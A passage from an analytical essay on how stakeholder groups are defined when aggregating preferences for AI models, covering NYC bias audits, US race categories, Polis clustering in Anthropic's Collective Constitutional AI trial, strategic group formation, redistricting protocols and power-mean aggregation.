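Those changes also show who influenced the rules. The 2 per cent exclusion was added only in the final version, after comments from employers, law firms, developers and advocacy groups. *Auditing Work* counts 13 civil society organisations among the 46 commenters in the last round and notes that labour unions were poorly represented. Vendors lobbied for a narrower definition of the tools covered. Under the final definition, a tool counts only if its output outweighs every other factor or overrules human judgement, and employers largely decide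 for themselves whether theirs does. The process was also slow, as the City Council passed the law in late 2021 but enforcement could not begin until July 2023, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in between.

Official categories are also subject to political pressure, sometimes from a different level of government. Bricker Graydon's *EEOC Votes To Rescind Data Reporting Requirements* reports that the commission voted 2–1 on July 21, 2026, to propose abolishing the EEO-1 form, which it called "potentially unconstitutional". The law firm Ogletree Deakins cites, as part of the background, an executive order that told federal agencies to give low priority to claims based on unequal outcomes. The firm also reports that the EEOC has planned to withdraw parts of the federal guidelines that the city cites for its calculations. The city defines its categories by reference to the federal form, so abolishing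 the form could leave them without a current definition. Colorado, by contrast, requires employers to keep reporting in the EEO-1 format of March 1, 2026, whatever the federal government does, according to Littler's *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements*.

Auditors can adapt much faster. An auditor who knows a system well might notice that it treats older applicants or people with disabilities badly and add those groups at once. The city describes its requirements as a minimum, so auditors are free to do this. But Gerchick and colleagues found that nearly every audit covered only the categories the law requires.

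Payment is the most likely explanation. The audited company or its vendor chooses and pays the auditor, and adding a group to the audit can only add bad news. The city bars auditors from having a financial interest in the companies they audit, but it keeps no list of approved auditors. Two interviewees in *Auditing Work* thought the fee might compromise independence. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that declared whether tools had "passed", and they found no published audit in which it had failed a tool in any respect. Many bias auditors also sell advice alongside the audit, whereas US law prohibits financial auditors from selling certain other services to their clients.

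On this evidence, a regulator should set the minimum list of groups and the measure, and auditors should be free to add groups but not to remove them. The city allows removal only under the 2 per cent exclusion. The regulator would also have to check the auditors' work. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suggest full inspections of a small random share of audited systems, which would probably catch more than the department's review of 32 summaries did.

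Such a list also would not fully determine the objective for reward aggregation, because a regulator that prescribed the groups but not their weights would leave the weights to the developer. Suppose a regulator required a developer to use the city's 14 combined groups, and the people counted were the applicants in the first worked example. If the groups were weighted equally, each of the 17 Native American women would count about 24 times as much as each of the 412 White men. If the groups were weighted by size, the 17 women together would have less than 1 per cent of the total weight.

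## Participants: groups computed from their own votes

Software can also compute the groups from how participants vote. Nobody then has to choose between race and age, or decide where to divide age bands. Anthropic tried this in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that works on public input into AI. They asked about 1,000 US adults to help write rules for a chatbot, used software to group them by their votes, and trained a model on the rules that had support across the groups.

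### Collective Constitutional AI

For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 people through a survey company, aiming for a representative sample by age, gender, income and geography. The participants used Polis, an open-source website that shows people short statements one at a time. They could agree, disagree or pass, and add their own statements. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators from the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) removed duplicate, nonsensical, hateful or off-topic statements, which left 275. Polis divided the participants into two opinion groups based on their votes, and the researchers ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, a score that is high only if both groups tend to agree with a statement.

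The constitution that Anthropic had written for its Claude models contained 95 distinct ideas, and the researchers wanted about as many. They went down the ranking until they had 95, which put the cut-off at a score of 0.723. After merging similar statements, they had 75 principles, which they used to train a model with constitutional AI.

Two statements on whether the common good or individual liberty should come first were left out of the final constitution because the groups disagreed on them. One was that the AI should put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights, and the other was that it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The constitution has no principle on this question.

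A chart of the two groups shows 708 and 386 people, a total of 1,094, which is 92 more than took part. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), a blog post on the trial, explains that the chart uses raw data from before the team removed invalid participants and statements, which probably accounts for the difference.

### How Polis forms the groups

Huang and colleagues used Polis's standard method, which Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe as follows:

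1. The software builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It enters 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass, and fills every gap with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out anyone with fewer than seven votes.
2. Principal components analysis finds the two directions in which the votes differ most and uses them to place everyone on a two-dimensional map. People who vote alike end up close together.
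3. An algorithm called k-means divides the map into $k$ groups by looking for $k$ centres that are as close as possible to the people around them. Each person belongs to the nearest centre. Polis tries this with two, three, four and five groups.
4. Polis keeps the number of groups with the best silhouette score.

The silhouette score measures how clearly the groups separate. If a person's average distance is $a$ to the members of their own group and $b$ to those of the nearest other group, their score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. The score is close to 1 for someone deep inside a compact group and close to 0 for someone on the border. Polis averages these scores and, to stop the display from flickering, switches to a new number of groups only after that number has had the highest average four times in a row.

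The score compares a person's own group with another one, so it can't be calculated for a single group, and Polis always reports at least two, however much people agree. Anthropic's post reports a high degree of consensus on most statements, although Polis identified two opinion groups. The Polis result is therefore no evidence that there were two camps. Huang and colleagues also calculated a polarisation index, which is 0 when all votes are on one side and 1 when they split evenly. The median statement scored 0.25, which is what a split of 87.5 to 12.5 per cent would give if nobody passed.

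Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, studied 119 Polis conversations held between 2017 and 2025 and recalculated the number of groups from the final votes where possible:

| Number of groups | Reported by Polis (114 conversations) | Recalculated (112 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74.6% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 13.4% |
| 4 | 5.3% | 13.4% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 10.7% |

The two numbers differed in 42 of 112 conversations, and in 33 of these the recalculation found more groups. They differ because Polis starts each update from the previous result, so the order in which votes arrive can affect the groups. Gelauff doesn't claim that the recalculated numbers are better. Gelauff also couldn't reproduce Polis's assignment of people to groups from the data it exports, and anyone else checking a reported grouping would have the same difficulty. The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains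 Polis, acknowledges in *Opinion Groups* that there is no one "right way" to detect groups, and that k-means finds a limited range of patterns but is predictable and easy to interpret.

Missing votes add to the uncertainty. In the Anthropic trial, votes filled at most 14 per cent of the table, and averages filled the rest. According to *Datasets*, a documentation page for software that analyses Polis data, the share was 4 per cent in a 2025 conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, which had nearly 7,900 participants and 3,983 statements. The Japanese platform Japan Choice offered only 8 to 20 statements in each of its 2025 and 2026 conversations, and participants voted on almost all of them, which makes groups based on those votes much easier to defend.

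### The arithmetic of group-aware consensus

A statement's group-aware consensus is the product of its estimated agreement rates in all the groups:

$$C(s) = \prod_{g} P_g(s), \qquad P_g(s) = \frac{1 + \text{agree votes in } g}{2 + \text{all votes in } g}$$

Passes count as votes, so they lower the score. The added 1 and 2 pull a rate towards one half when there are few votes.

If a group's reward is its agreement rate, the $K$-th root of this product for $K$ groups is Nash welfare with equal weights. Taking the root doesn't change the order of the statements, so ranking them by group-aware consensus is the same as ranking them at $p = 0$ with equal group weights. With groups of 708 and 386, a member of the smaller group has 1.8 times the weight of a member of the larger one.

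The rates in this example are illustrative, not results from the trial. Suppose 95 per cent of the larger group and 55 per cent of the smaller one agree with a lopsided statement, while 76 per cent of each group agree with an even one. The lopsided statement scores 0.95 × 0.55 ≈ 0.52 and the even one 0.76 × 0.76 ≈ 0.58. The even statement ranks higher, although the lopsided one has more support across both groups combined, at about 81 per cent compared with 76 per cent. Small and colleagues present the score as a protection against the tyranny of the majority.

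The protection depends on the groups. If a group splits into two halves that both agree at the old rate, the scores are:

| Groups | Lopsided statement | Even statement | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 0.81 | 0.76 | Lopsided |
| Larger and smaller group | 0.52 | 0.58 | Even |
| Larger group split in two | 0.50 | 0.44 | Lopsided |
| Smaller group split in two | 0.29 | 0.44 | Even |

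Splitting the larger group puts its favourite statement back in the lead, because the group's 95 per cent agreement rate now enters the product twice. Ranking statements by their lowest agreement rate in any group would avoid this, since that statement's lowest rate stays at 55 per cent however often a group splits in this way. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) uses the lowest rate across political groups as its basic measure of consensus. But as with any max-min rule, a tiny group could then decide the result.

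Splitting a group also lowers a statement's score or leaves it about the same, because the product of two rates is never above the lower of them, and the lower of two subgroups' rates is never above the rate of the whole group. The added 1 and 2 can disturb this slightly when votes are few. A fixed cut-off therefore becomes stricter as the number of groups rises. If support is the same in every group, a statement needs 72 per cent support to pass a cut-off of 0.723 with one group, about 85 per cent with two, 90 per cent with three and 94 per cent with five. New statements also need more votes from each group. If every group casts the same number of votes and all are in favour, a statement needs five votes per group to pass with two groups, but eight with three.

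Huang and colleagues avoided most of this problem because they fixed the number of ideas, not the cut-off. With three groups, all the scores would have been lower, and they would have lowered the cut-off to reach 95 ideas. The problem is greater for anyone who reuses their cut-off. CIP's *Community Models* describes a tool that uses group-aware consensus to help communities write their own constitutions. Its first users included Sri Lankan journalists and people returning from long prison terms. If the tool applied the same cut-off everywhere, a community that Polis divided into three groups would have to agree more closely than one with two. Taking the $K$-th root of each score before applying the cut-off would remove this difference.

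### What another number of groups would have changed

Anthropic published the votes and the code, so researchers can test how using two groups affected the constitution. Neither the paper nor the blog post reports results for other numbers of groups, and Huang and colleagues leave tests of such methodological choices to future work.

Still, the published scores limit how much regrouping could have changed the results. Every statement that passed scored at least 0.723, and the score is the product of the two groups' agreement rates. Neither rate can be above 1, so estimated agreement with these statements was at least 72 per cent in both groups. They would also have had clear majority support if everyone had been in one group. Regrouping would mainly have affected statements near the cut-off, and there may have been many of these, because the median score was 0.70.

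The grouping is very unlikely to have decided the outcome for both statements about liberty and the common good. The statements nearly contradict each other, so few people would have agreed with both. If nobody did, their support across all participants adds up to at most 100 per cent, and at least one of them would have failed even if everyone had been in one group.

The trained model would probably have behaved much the same if a few of its principles had been different. Huang and colleagues compared it with a model trained on Anthropic's constitution, which shared only about half its concepts with the participants' principles. The two models did equally well in mathematics and language understanding. The only clear difference was the trained model's lower score for social bias, which Anthropic's post describes as small. But the tests didn't measure how well either model followed its principles,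 so they could have missed differences on the subjects where the groups disagreed.

### Participants or programmers?

Participants have some power in Polis. They write most of the statements, and nobody assigns them to a group by hand. Polis's groups are also visible, unlike the hidden clusters a developer might fit to people's choices. The software can show people where they are on the map and which statements set their group apart.

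But Small and colleagues chose the rules that turn votes into groups: the seven-vote minimum (which they call "somewhat arbitrary"), the two dimensions, the limit of two to five groups, and the silhouette score. A participant who thinks there are six camps, or just one, cannot express this by voting. These choices have had influence beyond one trial. In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways for the public to steer AI. Moats and Ganguly (2024), in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, found that almost all the projects were variations on Polis, though they used different mathematical procedures to find consensus. According to Gelauff, two platforms, Agora and Finland's Voxit, had replaced Polis's clustering code with an independent implementation by August 2026.

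The software also selects which statements people see, and therefore which votes it can use to group them. Its formula gives higher priority to statements that people agree with, that few people pass on, and that help separate the groups. Gelauff calculates that after ten votes, a statement with unanimous support has 121 times the priority of one that everybody rejects, if they separate the groups equally well. But from March 2025 to July 2026, a bug gave all statements the same priority. This changed the data used to form the groups, and participants had no obvious way to notice.

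The people who set up a conversation, the conveners, also have influence. They invite the participants, remove statements, and write "seed" statements to start the conversation. In Gelauff's data, 29 per cent of the votes on opening seeds were disagreements, compared with 17 per cent for participants' statements. The map depends on how votes differ, so seeds probably shape the groups out of proportion to their number. Huang and colleagues wrote 21 seeds and marked eight of them as potentially controversial. They argue that the seeds are unlikely to have made a material difference, because 275 statements remained in the end. This is plausible for the list of principles but less so for the groups, because the groups split on two statements about liberty and the common good, and both were seeds.

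The software's authors therefore have more control than the participants over how the groups are drawn. This is safer than giving that control to a developer who fits clusters after seeing the rewards, because the software's authors published their rules two years before the Anthropic trial and had no evident stake in which principles won. Gelauff advises conveners to run their own analysis once a conversation has closed, since Polis's groups may not be the best description of the final votes. That is good advice for understanding a debate, but it would let a convener with a stake in the outcome choose the groups after seeing the votes, unless they had announced their method before voting started.

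Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that tools like Polis should serve as compasses that help people explore where they agree, and should not make binding decisions. An arbitrary number of groups does little harm when people go on to discuss the resulting map, but it matters more when a score and a cut-off settle what goes into a model's training, as they largely did in the Anthropic trial.

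### Voting to form a group

People who know how the groups are computed can vote in ways that change them. Conitzer and colleagues note that every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards insincere votes. In their example, an evaluator would honestly rate an answer 3 and expects two others to rate it 6. Rating it 0 instead lowers the average from 5 to 4. Using the median removes this incentive, because the median is 6 either way, but it doesn't help when people vote to influence who is in which group.

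Suppose 100 of 1,000 participants want to block a statement that 90 per cent of the others support. If these opponents are spread evenly over two groups, the statement has 81 per cent support in each and scores 0.66. If they form their own group and all vote against the statement, that group's estimated rate of support is 1/102. The score then drops below 0.01 however popular the statement is elsewhere, which gives a tenth of the participants a veto.

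The 100 could get their own group by agreeing to vote identically on many statements, and against the majority wherever possible. Identical votes put them at almost the same point on the map, and the silhouette score is higher when groups are compact and far from the rest. They could also submit many statements on the subject that sets them apart, since each statement adds a column to the table. A majority could hide a minority the same way, by adding statements on some other dispute until the map mostly reflects that dispute.

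This strategy would require the 100 to vote against statements they like, which their group would then block too. It may also fail, because Polis might form only two groups and place the 100 in a larger one. Even if they succeed, their veto can't directly get a statement adopted. But where the number of ideas is fixed, as in the Anthropic trial, each statement they block makes room for the next one in the ranking.

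People could also form a group on purpose by enrolling extra participants. Polis usually recognises people by a browser cookie, so somebody who clears their cookies can count as a new person. In Gelauff's data, the median first session consisted of 28 votes and lasted about four minutes. At that speed, casting the seven votes needed to enter the clustering takes about a minute. Gelauff excluded two of 271 conversations because the integrity of the votes was in doubt, but doesn't report a case in which people formed a group on purpose. The risk was low in the Anthropic trial because a survey company recruited the participants, who had to cast up to 30 votes before they could add a statement. Their instructions did not mention opinion groups. In a public consultation on a widely used model, people would have a stronger motive to enrol extra participants and would probably find it easier.

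Better clustering can't solve this problem, because the votes of an organised bloc may look just like those of a sincere minority with unusual views. An algorithm that ignored small, compact groups would fail the minorities that group-aware consensus is meant to protect. Checking voters' identities or inviting a random sample is more promising, because either one limits who can vote without penalising unusual opinions.

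### Letting people declare their group

Participants could instead say which group they belong to. Polis already has meta-statements, such as "I currently own a cat", which conveners use to interpret the groups. The software leaves these out when it calculates the groups, but a convener could use the answers to define groups directly.

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) reports results by age, gender, religion, race, education and political party. In this project, one of ten that OpenAI funded, more than 1,500 people helped write policy guidelines for AI over two weeks, at a cost of about $10,000. The guidelines had 75 to 81 per cent support overall, and at least 70 to 75 per cent in every group. These figures are easier to understand than a score of 0.723 for two unnamed groups. People know which categories they belong to, and can object if an important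 one is missing.

However, people can switch groups strategically more easily when they declare their own membership. Suppose 90 per cent of group A's 700 members and 80 per cent of group B's 300 members support a statement. The score is 0.72. If 60 of the statement's 70 opponents in A declare themselves members of B, support rises to 98 per cent in A but falls to 67 per cent in B, and the score drops to 0.66. The 60 can do this without changing their votes, whereas in Polis they would have to vote differently to change groups. Political power-sharing systems that let voters choose their community can create the same incentive.

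This would be harder if people had to declare their group before seeing any statements and couldn't change it afterwards, because they wouldn't yet know where their votes would count most. Averaging the groups' rates at $p = 1$ with size weights would remove the incentive, but the minority would lose the extra protection the groups were meant to provide.

The convener would normally still have to write the list of groups. Declared groups also require people to reveal things about themselves. Huang and colleagues chose not to analyse participants' votes by demographic group, partly for privacy and partly because they didn't want to claim that participants spoke for particular groups. Their paper therefore can't show whether the two opinion groups differed in age, income or gender, or whether a minority that opposed some of the 75 principles was spread across both.

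## Fixing the groups in advance

Asking participants to declare their group before they see any statements is one case of a broader defence, in which a developer settles all the groups before anyone knows how rewards fall across them. The argument for it has three steps:

1. People can choose groups for their effect on the result only if they can predict that effect.
2. Nobody can predict it before someone has measured the rewards.
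3. So whoever settles the groups before then cannot be choosing them for their effect.

Even if precommitment works, it only ensures that nobody chose the groups to get a particular result. The groups still influence which policy wins. In the four-person example, Y wins under 10 of the 15 partitions, so picking one at random would make Y win two-thirds of the time.

### Predicting rewards before measuring them

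The second step is doubtful. In *Fair Division and Redistricting*, Landau and Su (2014) point out that political parties draw electoral districts before anybody votes, but predict the votes with growing accuracy from earlier elections and opinion polls. Developers can make similar predictions from published surveys and feedback on their previous models. Ali and colleagues found that gender predicts toxicity ratings and ethnicity doesn't. A developer who knows this could commit to ethnic groups before next year's model has any ratings.

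Suppose two ways of grouping stakeholders look equally reasonable, but the developer's preferred policy wins under only one. A developer with no information picks that grouping half the time, and a developer who has seen the rewards always picks it. A developer who has to choose before seeing the rewards, but can forecast them well enough, picks it nine times out of ten. Fixing the groups in advance then removes only a fifth of the advantage of seeing the rewards.

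Fixing the groups in advance is a defence borrowed from preregistration, in which researchers file their analysis plan before they see the data. Preregistration protects mainly against chance patterns, which tend to disappear in a new sample. But a developer who picks groups for their effect can rely on real differences between people, which will still be there in new data.

Some arrangements come closer to real ignorance. The developer could list several acceptable partitions and choose one by lot. If three out of ten partitions favour the developer's preferred policy, that policy wins 30 per cent of the time. The developer could still fill the list with favourable partitions unless outsiders contribute to it. It could also use one partition for many subjects. A developer who had to choose either gender or ethnicity for both toxicity and emotional awareness couldn't hide both of the gaps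 that Ali and colleagues found.

But people who don't know how rewards differ may choose groups with nearly equal average rewards, which do little for the badly off. A developer needs that knowledge to find the groups that matter, even though it could also use it to rig them.

### What the commitment has to cover

Deciding to group people by ethnicity leaves most of the choices open. Statistical Policy Directive No. 15, the US government's standard for data on race and ethnicity, shows how many choices remain. The White House's Office of Management and Budget revised it after two years of work and more than 20,000 public comments (OMB, 2024).

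The first things to fix are the attribute and its cut-points. The revised standard has seven minimum categories, including a new one for people of Middle Eastern or North African origin. Agencies must normally also collect more detailed categories that can be combined into the seven. A developer who fixed only the seven could still choose later whether to split "Asian" into Chinese, Indian, Filipino and so on.

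Fixed groups also need a rule for people who belong to more than one category. OMB describes three options. Agencies can count each person in every category that person chose, which makes the groups overlap. They can report the most common combinations separately, or put everyone who chose more than one category into a single multiracial group. OMB warns that the last method may move over half of the people who identify as Native American or Pacific Islander out of those categories.

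The choice can change people's influence several times over. Suppose 60 people belong only to group A, 30 only to group B, and ten to both, and the groups have equal weights:

| Rule for the ten | Group sizes | Share of total weight held by the ten |
|---|---|---|
| Count them in A | 70, 30 | 7.1% |
| Count them in B | 60, 40 | 12.5% |
| Give them their own group | 60, 30, 10 | 33.3% |

Small groups raise a similar problem. When a group's sample is too small to report separately, OMB tells agencies to name the merged category after its parts instead of calling it "other". This labeling is honest, but it doesn't determine which groups the agency merges. A binding commitment would set a minimum size and specify which group each small one joins if it falls below that minimum.

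The commitment also has to specify the test for belonging to a group. OMB prefers people to report their own race and ethnicity, but their answers depend on how the question is worded. When researchers added the words "Note, you may report more than one group", fewer people chose several categories. Some commenters wanted the Middle Eastern category to include Armenians and Somalis, yet in a large test only 12.6 per cent of Armenians and no Somalis chose it. Meguerditchian (2026), in *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?*, estimates the group at 3.1 million people in 2024 if only ancestry counts, and 5.2 million if birthplace, language, race and family relationships count too. Someone who fixed the category but not the test for membership could therefore still make the group two thirds larger by changing the test.

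Finally, the developer needs a rule for later changes. OMB promises a review every ten years but reserves the right to start one at any time. A developer with the same freedom could redefine the groups whenever it disliked a result. It would be safer if every change applied only to future models and the developer had to announce it before collecting data for those models.

### How often researchers keep to their plans

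Researchers may not follow even a complete plan. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Dream to Reality*, checked 27 preregistered studies published in *Psychological Science* between 2015 and 2017. Only two followed their plans completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed all its departures and nine disclosed none.

Evidence on subgroups in medicine is closer to the problem of stakeholder groups. Kasenda, Schandelmaier and colleagues (2014), in *Subgroup Analyses in Randomised Controlled Trials*, compared published trials with the protocols that researchers had submitted to ethics committees. In 81 publications, the researchers said they had planned their subgroup analyses in advance, but for 28 of them the protocol didn't support this.

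These studies are fairly old, and many departures were probably harmless, such as those forced by recruiting fewer people than planned. But the researchers knew that others could compare their papers with a filed document, and many still didn't report the differences. A developer has more money at stake, and outsiders usually can't see its training run. Its commitment is worth little unless an independent party can compare the groups it used with the groups it announced, which requires some disclosure.

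### The cost of a fixed list

The longer a list of groups stays fixed, the worse it may fit the people it classifies. OMB issued Directive 15 in 1977 and revised it only in 1997 and 2024. In the 2020 census, 43.5 per cent of the people who identified as Hispanic or Latino, more than 23 million, either gave no race or fell under "Some Other Race" alone. Before 2024, the standard also classified people of Middle Eastern or North African origin as White, and New York's hiring audits still do. In a two-step objective, such a category can hide a badly served minority within it for decades.

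The list has also been hard to update. The 2024 revision gave agencies until March 2029 to adopt the new categories. In September 2025, OMB (2025) confirmed that the revision was still in effect but postponed two of its deadlines. New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported in December that officials were considering not using the new categories at all. OMB (2026) gave agencies another year, until March 2027, to submit their plans for adopting them. TPM's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026) reports that the Census Bureau announced in May that its 2027 American Community Survey would use the 1997 standard, although it had confirmed the opposite in April. A think tank founded by OMB's current director has called the new standard "woke".

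In September 2026, the administration went further and proposed to stop asking about race in the 2030 census (Wang, 2026, *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census*). This was still a proposal in November, when Meguerditchian wrote that nobody knew whether or when the new categories would take effect.

A developer who promises to use "the official categories" lets whoever controls those categories next choose the groups. Naming a dated version, as Colorado does for its employer reports, avoids this but keeps that version's mistakes. A developer who names the 1997 version in late 2026, when the alternative is well known, is choosing to count people of Middle Eastern origin as White.

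### Predetermined and self-determined groups

Countries that share power between communities have faced the same choice, which the political scientist Arend Lijphart discussed in *Self-Determination versus Pre-Determination of Ethnic Minorities in Power-Sharing Systems* (1995). Under predetermination, a constitution names the groups and gives each a share of power. Under self-determination, people form the groups through their own choices, for example by voting for parties under proportional representation, which gives each party seats in line with its votes.

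Lijphart prefers self-determination because the state doesn't have to decide which groups deserve recognition or assign individuals to them. People can also organise around something other than ethnicity, and a group's share changes with its support. Predetermined shares can stay in place after the facts behind them have changed. Lebanon, for instance, kept a ratio of six Christian members of parliament to five Muslim ones from the 1940s until a peace agreement in 1989, without holding a new census.

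Fixing the groups in advance can exclude people who belong to none of them, as the case of Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina shows. The constitution that ended the Bosnian war in 1995 names Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs as "constituent peoples". The presidency has one member from each, and the House of Peoples, the upper chamber of parliament, has five from each. Dervo Sejdić is Roma and Jakob Finci is Jewish, so neither could stand for these offices without declaring himself a member of another people. In 2009, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this was discrimination. The court accepted that the arrangement had originally helped to bring peace, but did not accept that this still justified excluding everyone else.

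By the end of 2024, fifteen years later, Bosnia had still not changed its constitution to comply. Any amendment needs the approval of the House of Peoples, whose 15 members all belong to the three named peoples. If a developer lets the existing groups vote on adding another, those groups will have a similar reason to refuse, since under equal weights every new group reduces their influence.

A partition of chatbot users wouldn't exclude anybody so completely, unless the developer dropped people who fit no category. But self-determined groups are easier to exploit here than in Lijphart's example. Proportional representation weights groups by size, so a party gains little by splitting in two. Under equal weights or max-min, people can gain a great deal by forming another group, as the organised bloc in Polis would.

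The two approaches can be combined. A developer could publish a fixed list and let any set of people above a minimum size petition to join it before a stated date. After that date, nobody could add a group or switch between groups. This would have given Sejdić and Finci a way onto the list, while making it harder for people to form a group in response to the results. It would still favour communities that are already organised.

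### Dividing the power to draw the groups

Precommitment relies on ignorance, which is hard to arrange. Pegden, Procaccia and Yu (2017), in *A partisan districting protocol with provably nonpartisan outcomes*, take a different approach to electoral districts, which works even if both parties can predict every vote. They call it "I cut, you freeze". For a state with $n$ districts, it goes as follows:

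1. The first party divides the whole state into $n$ districts with equal populations.
2. The second party chooses one of these districts and freezes it, so that nobody can change it again. It then redraws the rest of the state as $n - 1$ districts.
3. The first party freezes one of the new districts and redraws what is left. The parties continue to alternate until every district is frozen.

Each party draws about half of the final districts, but its opponent chooses which of the districts it draws to freeze. The opponent is unlikely to freeze a district that is too favourable to the party that drew it.

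Suppose 30 voters are divided into three districts, and 12 support party A while 18 support party B. If A drew the map alone, it could win two districts by six to four and leave the third entirely to B. If B drew it alone, it could win all three by six to four. Under the protocol, A might start with its best map. B then freezes the district that contains only its own supporters and redraws the other two, putting ten supporters of A in one and two supporters of A with eight of B in the other. A wins one district and B wins two. If both sides play their best, the result is the same when B starts.

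Pegden and colleagues prove what happens as the number of districts grows, if districts can have any shape. A party with a share $\alpha$ of the voters wins this share of the seats:

$$2\alpha^2 \ \text{ if } \alpha \le \tfrac12, \qquad 1 - 2(1-\alpha)^2 \ \text{ if } \alpha > \tfrac12$$

The protocol can be compared with letting one party draw everything:

| Party's share of voters | Seats if it draws the map | Seats if its opponent does | Seats under the protocol |
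|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 0% | 8% |
| 40% | 80% | 0% | 32% |
| 60% | 100% | 20% | 68% |

So the result depends less on who draws the boundaries, and a majority of voters gets a majority of seats, up to rounding. But small minorities still win far less than their share.

With few districts, the first move also matters. If there are only two, freezing one fixes the other, so the first party has in effect drawn the whole map. A party with 51 per cent of the voters then wins both seats if it starts and only one if its opponent does. *Utility Ghost* (2018) reports a substantial first-move advantage at realistic numbers of districts, although Pegden and colleagues had expected no significant advantage in practice. It proposes that the parties instead take turns assigning small areas to districts, which nearly removes the advantage. *The Fairness of Redistricting Ghost* (Liang and Amenta,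 2024) proves that under this alternative, if everybody's vote is fixed and known and geography doesn't matter, a minority party can always win at least its proportional share, rounded to a whole number, minus one seat.

### Adapting the protocol to stakeholder groups

The guarantee on seats would carry over directly only if there were two policies, the groups were equal in size, and each group backed the policy that most of its members prefer. A two-step objective uses average rewards instead, so a narrow majority no longer decides its group's position by itself. A developer would need a new proof for each exponent and weighting scheme.

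Another of the protocol's guarantees could do harm. Pegden and colleagues show that for any population the size of one district, either party can ensure that no district contains more than $2/\sqrt{n}$ of it. This limit is half of the population with 16 districts and a fifth with 100, but with four or fewer it guarantees nothing. In elections, the guarantee protects minorities from a party that wants to waste their votes by packing them into one district. Under max-min, however, a badly served minority usually wants a group of its own. A hostile player could use the same strategy to split up the minority and hide how badly a policy serves it.

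The players would also need limits on the groups they can draw. Without limits, they would sort individuals by their rewards and produce groups that nobody could recognise. They could instead build groups from small existing categories, such as combinations of age and region, much as parties can build districts from census tracts.

The hardest change is to allow more than two parties, which the proofs don't cover. With two, one's loss is the other's gain, so each has a reason to block the most harmful groups the other draws. With three, the party that freezes a group may not care that the group hurts someone else, and two parties can cooperate against the third.

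A simpler procedure from Landau and Su is easier to extend. Two parties rank a list of proposed maps, and they adopt the one whose worse ranking is best. With ten proposals, neither party gets anything below its sixth choice. If $k$ parties rank $m$ proposals in the same way, the guarantee becomes

$$\text{worst rank} \le m - \left\lfloor \frac{m-1}{k} \right\rfloor$$

because each party can rule out its $\lfloor (m-1)/k \rfloor$ least favourite proposals and at least one will remain. With three parties and ten proposals, the worst possible result for anyone is their seventh choice. With five parties it is their ninth, so the procedure protects them only from their last choice.

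Either way, someone has to decide who the parties are, and the parties are themselves stakeholder groups. A developer could share the job of defining the groups with an organisation that represents users. But the organisation would protect a minority of users only if it knew about them and was willing to spend one of its turns on them.

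## Aggregating person by person

A developer can also do without groups. Each person then has their own reward, and the power mean combines the people directly:

$$M_p = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

Aggregating person by person means nobody has to choose an attribute, set a cut-point or decide which parties negotiate. By the invariance theorem, it gives the same score as every partition into groups when both steps use the same exponent and size weights. In the four-person example, X scores 38.7 and Y wins.

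At $p = 1$ the change makes no difference, because the partition has no effect there under size weights. The ordinary average can also leave a minority with nothing. Suppose 95 per cent of people get 60 from policy A and 55 from policy B, while the other 5 per cent get 0 from A and 50 from B:

| Exponent | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.0 | 54.8 | A |
| ½ | 54.2 | 54.7 | B |
| 0 | 0 | 54.7 | B |

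The lower exponents pick B even though nobody has identified the 5 per cent as a group. In a two-step objective, their protection would depend on the boundaries. If every group contained the same mix of people, each would average 57 under A, and A would win at any exponent. (At $p = 0$ a single reward of zero rules a policy out, which gives any one person a veto, so a developer may prefer an exponent like one half.)

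The case for aggregating person by person therefore depends on using an exponent below 1, and errors in individual rewards do the most damage at those exponents.

### Errors in individual rewards

A developer can't observe a person's reward and has to estimate it from their choices. At $p = 1$, estimates that are too high for some people and too low for others cancel out. At $p = 0$ they don't, because an underestimate lowers the logarithm by more than an equal overestimate raises it. For a true reward $r$ and errors with a standard deviation of $\sigma$,

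$$E[\log \hat r\,] \approx \log r - \frac{\sigma^2}{2r^2}$$

With a reward of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, the loss is 0.08, which lowers the score by about 8 per cent. The formula counts the errors as if they were real inequality.

This can overturn a unanimous preference. Suppose everyone gets 50 from policy P and 47 from policy Q. P answers in an unfamiliar style that few comparisons cover, so half the estimates for P are 20 points too high and half are 20 too low. The errors for Q are split the same way but are only 5 points. P then scores $\sqrt{70 \cdot 30} \approx 45.8$ and Q scores $\sqrt{52 \cdot 42} \approx 46.7$, so Q ranks higher. Recruiting more people wouldn't help, because the bias is the same for each of them. Collecting four times as many comparisons from each person would roughly halve the errors and reduce P's loss from 0.08 to 0.02.

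Max-min is worse, as it was with finely split groups. If 1,000 people all get a reward of 50 and the estimation errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20, the lowest estimate will be around −15. If one of them actually gets only 30, that person will have the lowest estimate less than 2 per cent of the time.

Many datasets don't record who made each choice. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that anonymous comparisons aren't enough to learn how answers rank by average reward. In the earlier example, answer x wins 47 per cent of its comparisons with y. Anonymous data can't show whether everyone picks x 47 per cent of the time, or a fifth of the people pick it 95 per cent of the time and the rest 35 per cent. In the first case y has the higher average reward, and in the second x does.

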